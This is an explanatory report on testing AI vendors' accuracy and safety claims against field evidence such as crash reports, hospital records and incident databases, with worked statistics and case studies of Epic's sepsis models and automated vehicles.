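# Reliability claims for deployed AI compared with field incident records

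## What does a reliability claim say, and what evidence from real use could test it?

A vendor claim is any figure or statement about accuracy or safety that the maker or seller of an AI product publishes. A hospital that buys software to warn of sepsis, a police force that buys face recognition and a driver who buys a car that steers itself all rely on such claims, because they have few measurements of their own before the purchase. Once the product is in use, evidence of how it behaves builds up in crash reports, hospital records, audits, insurance files and court papers. This evidence is the product's field record.

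Vendors measure their products to develop and sell them, while regulators mostly collect reports to spot trouble. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue from the case of automated driving that every entry in a regulator's file can be accurate and the file can still give no basis for ranking systems. Anyone comparing a claim with a field record first has to work out what the claim means.

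### Four kinds of claim

Some claims give accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. An invented example is "our software finds 95 percent of the tumours in 2,000 test scans". Others give an error rate across all uses ("fewer than one in 10,000 of our summaries contains a serious mistake") or compare the product with people ("our cars crash half as often as human drivers"). Many are broad and contain no numbers, such as "our assistant is safe and hallucination-free". A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact.

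Different kinds of reliability claims need different evidence. An outsider can check a test-set figure only with the test set, or a similar one, and the exact measure. To check an error rate among all uses, someone must read a sample of real outputs and decide what counts as an error. A comparison with people requires the same count for people who do the same work in the same conditions. A claim that a system is "safe" can't be tested until "safe" is defined.

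Vendors often leave out performance results. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 fact sheets that vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that share tools for buying AI. The form asks how the vendor measures performance and what the current results are. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure but gave no number for it. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public dataset. The form is voluntary and also serves as marketing, so the share of vendors that omit results may well differ where the law requires evidence.

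### The measures behind the figures

A vendor could advertise any of three different figures as a screening tool's "accuracy". Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and raises an alert for 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients for whom it raises no alert, is 90 percent. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 80 out of 170, or 47 percent, and would be lower if the disease were rarer.

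Most such tools produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that a system ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUC value by itself shows that a model is useful. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the ranking would be the same, but no woman would then reach the level at which doctors consider extensive surgery.

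The source of the data behind a figure also matters. Developers usually begin with internal validation, which tests the model on people from the same population as the data used to build it. External validation tests it on data from other places or people, and is most convincing when done by someone independent of the developer.

An incident is an event in which an AI system's use or failure led to harm, and a near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Databases and laws distinguish between the two differently. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses with AI, though mature high-risk industries collect such reports routinely. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, scans read or alerts issued. The incident rate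 is the number of incidents divided by exposure. If exposure is unknown, a rising incident count may mean that the product has become more dangerous, that it is being used more or that people are reporting incidents more diligently, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

### Where evidence from real use comes from

Compulsory reports reveal events that a company might prefer to keep quiet. In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and certain driver assistance systems. Investigators can find a recurring fault in these reports, but they cannot calculate a crash rate from them, because companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and several companies may report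 the same crash. NHTSA therefore warns that the number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has asked the regulator to require standard mileage figures. Some crashes also go unreported because, as NHTSA acknowledges, the maker of a privately owned car may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post.

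Voluntary reports from users and staff can catch incidents that a maker's own monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. However, a low count of voluntary reports may only mean that few people bothered to report.

An audit, in which an outsider checks a batch of a product's decisions, can find errors that nobody has complained about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes how the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. But an audit covers one stretch of time and usually one place, and the auditor needs access to the decisions.

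Hospital data come closer to a full test. The records show the tool's alerts and what happened to the patients, including those for whom no alert sounded, so a researcher can calculate sensitivity, which is impossible from incident reports alone. But when a tool predicts an event, an alert may lead to treatment that prevents it, which makes the alert look like a mistake. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

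Insurance claims record the cost of damage, and insurers know how many vehicles they cover, so they can calculate the number of claims per vehicle. But these records leave out harm that nobody claimed for, and they may not show whether the AI system was switched on.

Lawsuits sometimes uncover evidence that no other route provides. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care hours, and despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann writes that the errors had affected more than 19 percent of the people in the programme. However, courts see only the cases that somebody can afford to bring, and a settlement may leave the facts undecided.

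Press-based databases cover the widest range of incidents but are the weakest guide to how often they occur. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, but it depends on journalism and so, as Hoffmann notes, over-represents incidents that attract attention. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) add in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such collections contain only what somebody published or volunteered. Entries also differ in how many cases they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found twelve entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few summarised harm to many people. Such a database can show that a type of failure occurs and give a minimum number of cases, but it can't provide a rate.

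### Why a claim and a field record can differ

Performance in use most often differs from performance in testing because the patients or roads are different. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe an outside test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.76 in the developers' own data. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank, not because the models were worse. Likewise, a driving system's good record on dry city streets does not show how reliable it is in snow. Populations also change after a model is built. Near the end of a 2001 to 2011 study in Britain and Ireland, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, put the average risk at 7.6 percent, when 2.8 percent of patients were dying.

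A maker may also update its software several times a year, so a reliability figure for one version may be compared with a field record that covers many versions.

Reliability also depends on the alert threshold. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a widely used sepsis alarm that caught only 33 percent of cases at a working alert threshold. The developer had published AUC figures, but hospitals could not have worked out that percentage from them.

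Test data sometimes give away the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a language model's training data may have included the test questions, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Medical images can give away the answer in subtler ways. A model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on its test set. When researchers compared patients matched for age, pain and a few other factors, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from clues about the patient, the urgency of the X-ray and the machine used.

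A tool's results in real use can depend on whether people catch its errors and whether they use it enough to benefit. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests in place of British visa applicants. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. Hoffmann attributes this partly to excessive trust in machine output. By contrast, in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Lobentanzer reviews, doctors used their AI note-takers in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15 percent never used them.

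A vendor and a researcher may also define error differently. IBM publicised agreement as high as 96 percent between its cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, and a panel of specialists on lung cancer. A Korean study of colon cancer found 48.9 percent agreement under a strict definition, and 65.8 percent when the researchers also accepted treatments that Watson had marked "for consideration". The change in definition accounts for the 17-point difference within the Korean study, but definitions cannot explain the whole gap between that study and IBM's figure, because the two studies looked at different cancers in different hospitals.

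Finally, an operator that evaluates its own system can choose which categories of event to count and which human baseline to use, and it often holds the only complete record of exposure. Lin and colleagues would still include operators in the evaluation, since there may be nothing to evaluate without their data. They ask operators to publish their definitions and methods so that others can repeat the analysis.

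### False, beside the point, or impossible to test

A field record can refute a reliability claim only if it tests what the vendor actually claimed. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. General-purpose text was a fair test because Workado had said it developed the detector with blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But the FTC also alleged that the underlying model was tuned only for academic writing. If Workado had advertised 98 percent accuracy on academic writing, the 53 percent result would not have refuted the claim. The case ended in a settlement, and the FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for such a claim when it makes it.

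A claim can also be true but irrelevant to the question being asked. One vendor in Kuehnert and colleagues' sample answered the GovAI form's question about performance by reporting a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That may be true, but a city cannot learn from it how often the reports are wrong. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong scores on standard tests often failed to bring reliable benefits in use. One cause it identifies is treating an easily measured score as if it were the outcome people care about. Twenty-eight selected cases cannot establish how common this is. Where it happens, the remedy is a different measurement rather than an accusation of lying.

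Some other claims are impossible for anyone outside the company to test. One fact sheet offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, put its rate of "severe" hallucinations below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general argued that the company's figures were inaccurate. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denies wrongdoing and stands by them. To confirm the rate, outside reviewers would need the definition of "severe" and would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination. Other claims can't be tested because exposure data is missing. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts abstain when the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than two orders of magnitude, and that they publish the abstention as a finding.

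Field records can also confirm a figure. MITRE (2025), a US nonprofit research organisation, pooled mileage data from several carmakers to measure how effective advanced driver assistance systems (features that warn, brake or steer) are. Some of the data came over remote links and some from visits to dealers, and the carmakers' reporting practices varied, but the results agreed with those of earlier studies.

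## How can a claim be compared with incident counts without being misled?

A reader comparing a vendor claim with a field record needs to know how many true cases there were to find, how much people used the product, how many incidents went unrecorded, and whether the claim and the record come from similar conditions. A mistake about any of these can reverse the conclusion. The examples introduced with "suppose" use invented round numbers.

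### Rare cases and false alerts

Suppose a tool makes 100,000 checks, of which 100 involve a true case. Its sensitivity is 96 percent, so it detects 96 of the 100 true cases. Its specificity is 99 percent, so it also raises false alerts for 1 percent of the 99,900 non-cases, or 999 checks. Of its 1,095 alerts, 96 are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 9 percent.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let p be the prevalence, the share of all checks that involve a true case. Correct alerts make up a share of the checks equal to sensitivity × p, and false alerts a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of both:

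PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If the vendor had tested the tool on a collection in which half the items were true cases, 99 percent of its alerts would have been correct. That figure and a customer's report of 9 percent could both be accurate, with the same sensitivity and specificity. A low positive predictive value in the field therefore does not refute a claim about sensitivity and specificity.

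When cases are rare, the share of alerts that are correct depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 100 percent would increase that share only from 8.8 to 9.1 percent, while raising specificity to 99.9 percent would increase it to 49 percent. Rounding also matters, because a specificity reported as "99 percent" could be anything from 98.5 to 99.5 percent, which would mean anywhere from about 1,500 false alerts to about 500. Overall accuracy, the share of all checks that the tool gets right, is of little help here, because a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate, compared with 99.0 percent for the tool in the example.

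### From counts to rates

Crash reports can increase because vehicles drive more miles, even if the vehicles haven't become more dangerous. US crash reports involving automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

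The mileage is the weak part of this calculation. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated the 2025 figure from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless cars, and from the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using only one of these estimates would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls with either estimate, provided companies reported the same proportion of their crashes in both years.

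Small counts also vary by chance. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k incidents in a given amount of use is then e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!, where μ is the average number of incidents for that amount of use and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For six incidents, the lower limit is the average at which six or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which six or fewer would occur that rarely. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* calculates these limits as 2.20 and 13.06. If a fleet has six crashes in 10 million miles, the best estimate is therefore 0.6 crashes per million miles, but the evidence is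 compatible with rates from 0.22 to 1.31.

Suppose also that human drivers would have had 12 crashes over the same distance. The vendor could truthfully say that its cars had half as many crashes, but 12 lies inside the interval, so luck could explain the difference. With 30 crashes against 60, the ratio is the same, but the interval runs from 20.2 to 42.8 and excludes 60.

Physicists often calculate such intervals as the count plus or minus its square root, but this gives a width of zero when the count is zero. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares the main methods and recommends Garwood's exact method. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that this method is conservative, because its 95 percent intervals contain the true average more than 95 percent of the time. But no Poisson interval allows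 for clustered incidents. If one faulty software update causes five crashes in a week, the interval will understate the real uncertainty.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A record with no incidents still leaves room for risk. If p is the chance of an incident in one unit of use, such as a mile or an operation, the chance of n units in a row without an incident is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

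(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 uses without an incident, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent. By the same rule, reviewers would need 300,000 summaries to test Pieces Technologies' claim about severe hallucinations.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of them had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. These records were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

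When no incidents have been observed, the calculated risk is an upper bound, and treating it as an estimate is misleading. Suppose one product has had no incidents in 1,000 uses and another has had two. The upper bound for the first is 0.3 percent and the estimate for the second is 0.2 percent, but this doesn't show that the first is more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing the two kinds of figure. A count of zero also means little if nobody looked for incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many people it covered and for how long.

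In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to travel without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Tests based on more common events need far less driving. To show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

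Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated vehicles in the United States had driven about 300 million miles in total by the end of 2025, which is more than the 275 million required. But that total combines several companies and many software versions, and 275 million miles is enough only if there were no deaths.

The required distance rises steeply once deaths occur. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Reducing it to 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet with a true death rate 20 percent below the human one. After 5 billion miles, there would be only an even chance that the data showed the fleet was safer. An 80 percent chance would require more than 11 billion miles.

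The website Driverless Future argues that the RAND calculation should use fatal crashes per mile instead of deaths per mile. The objection is sound because deaths in the same crash are not independent events. But on the site's own figures, the correction increases the required distance by only about 9 percent.

A larger disagreement concerns evidence from before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a Bayesian method, which combines the miles driven with a stated prior belief about how safe the car is. In one comparison, this reduced the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. The reduction is only as trustworthy as the evidence behind the prior belief. In an example with 43 deaths, the same method instead required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

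### Incidents that nobody recorded

The true number of incidents is the recorded number divided by the share the record captures. Suppose a product has 40 reports over 10 million miles. If the record captures 80 percent of incidents, there were 50, or 5 per million miles. If it captures 10 percent, there were 400, or 40 per million miles. A change in the share can also look like a change in safety. If a new law raises the share from 20 to 40 percent, reports will double even though the product is no more dangerous.

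Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles between an incident and a public database, which can explain why databases capture a low share of incidents. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record has to reach somebody who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If four in five incidents cleared each hurdle that they reached, only about 26 percent would enter the database.

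Since the share of incidents that get reported is rarely known, analysts can try a range of values. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes this method for medicines. Analysts test whether the number of cases is higher than chance would produce, first using only the definite cases, then all reported cases, and then all reported cases multiplied by up to 10. A conclusion that holds in every test does not depend on the exact amount of underreporting. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell drug companies in their guidance not to treat voluntary reporting rates as true frequencies.

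Two overlapping incident lists can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including those on neither list. Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 50, and 30 appear on both. List A includes 30 of B's 50 incidents, or 60 percent. If the lists are independent, A should also include about 60 percent of all incidents, so the estimated total is 60/0.6 = 100. In general, the estimated total is the size of A times the size of B, divided by the overlap. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting fish and other wild animals.

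Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tested the capture-recapture formula on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had registered 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 171 × 141 / 98, or about 246. The two lists together held 214 different deaths, so by this estimate about 32 were on neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* calculates the missing number directly, by multiplying the number of cases found only on the first list by the number found only on the second and dividing by the number on both. For Norway that is 73 × 43 / 98, again about 32.

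Gjertsen and colleagues then searched two compensation registers and found 32 more deaths. The exact match with the first estimate was partly luck. When they instead paired the inspectorate's list with the welfare agency's register, the estimate was 265, with an interval from 234 to 299. Still, both estimates were much closer to the four-register total than the official count of 171 was.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions the method requires: the lists are independent, researchers can match the same case across them, every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and nobody enters or leaves the population during the study. If a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too low. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious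 diseases*, hospital data often have this problem because the staff who code a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the other registers. Checking for this dependence requires at least three lists. Failed matches shrink the overlap and make the estimated total too high.

The estimate is unstable when the lists share few incidents. Suppose two lists have nine incidents each and share one. The basic formula gives a total of 81. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula, which adds one to the size of each list and to the overlap, then subtracts one from the result. For these lists, it gives 49. Neither figure deserves much confidence because the overlap is so small.

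The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are poor candidates for this method. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 9,218. Both rely mainly on news reports, so both are likely to include incidents that made headlines and miss those that stayed private. At best, their overlap could be used to estimate how many newsworthy incidents they missed. The OECD monitor also groups articles in a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can create a second entry, which makes it harder to match incidents between the two collections.

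Dependent lists can badly mislead, as an experiment with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) shows. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that kept a true count of every action. During the runs, the two components that passed on the activity logs shut down together and restarted, so both logs lost entries at the same time. The 95 percent interval estimated from these logs and a separate record of the system's final state contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. The interval estimated from the two logs alone contained it in only 10. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting all of those as failures would lower the success rate with all three records from 97 to 90 percent.

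Theodoro also simulated losses that depended on the type of action. When entries for actions invisible in the final state were a fifth more likely to go missing, the interval contained the true value in only 19 percent of trials. It was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have seen the problem from the estimate. To judge whether lists are independent, analysts have to look at how people and machines produce them.

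### Comparing like with like

Even complete records can mislead if one side has the easier job. Suppose a driving system and a group of human drivers each cover 10 million miles:

| Conditions | System | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 crashes in 9 million miles (2 per million) | 2 crashes in 2 million miles (1 per million) |
| Hard | 10 crashes in 1 million miles (10 per million) | 64 crashes in 8 million miles (8 per million) |

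The system has a higher crash rate than the humans in both conditions. But its overall rate is lower, at 2.8 crashes per million miles compared with 6.6 for the humans, because the system did most of its driving where crashes are rare. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to apply both sets of rates to the same mix of conditions. On the human drivers' mix, the system would have 2 × 2 + 8 × 10 = 84 crashes, compared with the humans' 66. This method requires mileage for each condition, which operators do not always publish, and enough driving in each to estimate a rate. A count of ten crashes has a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 18.4, so the system's true rate in hard conditions may not be worse than the humans' 8 per million. The mix of roads and drivers is also a central issue in Tesla's comparisons of its driver assistance with ordinary driving.

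The choice of human benchmark also affects the comparison. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, who die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and make it harder for a driverless car to beat. The benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994.

Unequal reporting thresholds can also reverse a result. Suppose that over the same distance a system has 80 crashes and human drivers have 120, and 40 percent of the crashes in each group are serious enough for a police report. If the company must report every contact, its records will show 80 crashes, while police records will show 48 for human drivers. The system will then appear to crash two-thirds more often than human drivers, even though it crashes less often.

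Google's early test cars show how much the reporting threshold can matter. Kalra and Paddock report that the cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, or 8.5 per million. Seven were too minor to require a report to the motor vehicle authorities. The other four give a rate of 3.1 per million, compared with 1.9 reported crashes per million for human drivers, or about 3.8 with an allowance for unreported ones. With only four crashes, the interval around the cars' rate is wide, from 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles. It includes both human figures, so these data do not show whether the cars or human drivers were safer.

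Some thresholds for counting incidents are harder to spot. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects to comparisons that count only crashes for which the system was more than 51 percent at fault, or only insurance claims that led to a payment. It adds that a good average can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. For example, a car could protect its passengers better than a human driver would but hit more cyclists.

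### The order in which to check a comparison

Anyone reading a published comparison can save work by checking the parts that no calculation can repair before turning to the statistics.

1. Compare what each side counts as an event, including the severity threshold and any rule about fault. If the definitions differ and the records do not allow a recount, the comparison fails here.
2. Find the exposure, who measured it, and whether it covers the same period and product version as the incidents. Without it there is no rate.
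3. For a tool that raises alerts, work out the positive predictive value that the claimed sensitivity and specificity would produce at the prevalence in the field. Only a result clearly below that value counts against the claim.
4. Ask how an incident would get onto each side's list, and recalculate with a low and a high share of incidents captured. If the answer flips, underreporting could explain the result.
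5. Compare the rates within each type of road, patient or task, and then apply them to the same mix.
6. Calculate the interval, or use the rule of three if there were no incidents. This comes last because an interval allows only for chance: if an earlier step has gone wrong, more data will just narrow it around the wrong answer.

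## Do clinical prediction tools and AI note-takers perform in hospitals and clinics as advertised?

Medicine offers some of the fairest tests of vendor claims because hospitals keep full records. The best-documented case is a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague and easy to miss. AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from a recording of the consultation, are much less well documented, partly because reviewers disagree about what counts as an error in a note.

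### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the patient record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's information sheet.

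In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, or about 6,900, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

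The AUC of 0.63 conflicts with Epic's claim, but the 12 percent does not refute it, since sepsis is rare. The conflict comes from two differences in definition. Epic counted a stay as a sepsis case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

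Singh thought Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. A hospital would ask whether the software can find cases that its doctors have not yet noticed, but the company had answered a different question.

Epic disputed the findings, saying in a press article stored in the AI Incident Database that the researchers ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also called their alert threshold relatively low and suitable for "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net". The threshold, a score of 6, was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold could not have changed the AUC.

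Epic also told TechTarget that the model was meant to find harder-to-recognise patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss. But the Michigan researchers wrote that it "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

When a later study found that the model's alerts came late, Epic objected that the study's threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Epic may have been right both times. But if a vendor publishes an AUC without the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds its customers use, it can object to the threshold in almost any outside test.

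The Epic sepsis model's performance also depends on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

### Predictions that come too late to help

In 2024 another Michigan team measured how much the timing of predictions matters, using scores the model had already produced for about 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5 percent of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes the results as percentages of correct predictions, but they are AUCs.

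Epic's sepsis model scored 87 percent on predictions from the whole stay, which is better than Epic had advertised. It scored 62 percent on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent, close to guessing, on those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect clinicians' suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, so a model that uses those orders can score very well without giving doctors new information. Anyone who tests a warning system therefore has to choose a cut-off time, and here that choice changed the result from very good to nearly useless.

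Other hospitals' results also fell short of Epic's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, pooled 22 external validations covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The average AUC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.79 for a model that predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care or deaths on the ward, 0.76 for an end-of-life index, 0.70 for readmissions and 0.62 for missed appointments. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, the average was below the bottom of the uncertainty range Epic had reported.

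Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of these studies tested its first-generation models. It pointed to a successful independent test of its current sepsis model and said it already advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally. The studies also differed widely in their patients and methods, so the averages are a poor guide to how a model would perform in a particular hospital. But the older results matter to many patients, because more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

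### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic told researchers in an online meeting that the AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own patients. To compare the health systems, the study set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

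| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The results supported Epic's claim. The new model's AUC was slightly below the company's range at one site, within it at another and above it at the other two. On the same patients, the original model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and at most 14 percent of its alerts were correct. The new model also kept most of its accuracy on a kind of test that the original model had failed. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new model's AUCs were 0.80 to 0.90.

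The table also shows that the AUC is a poor guide to daily use. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The thresholds also differed so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's.

The study's definition of sepsis may make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so untreated cases do not count as misses. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, making the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since the switch to the new model, which suggests that this effect was small.

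The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because Epic advises that early scores without one are unreliable. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60 percent to about 42 percent, although there is little time to warn of sepsis that develops within an hour of arrival.

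Results for the untuned version were less favourable. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently during 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, so its alerts could not influence the doctors. When they judged the model once per patient, by the highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every correct one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one, when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

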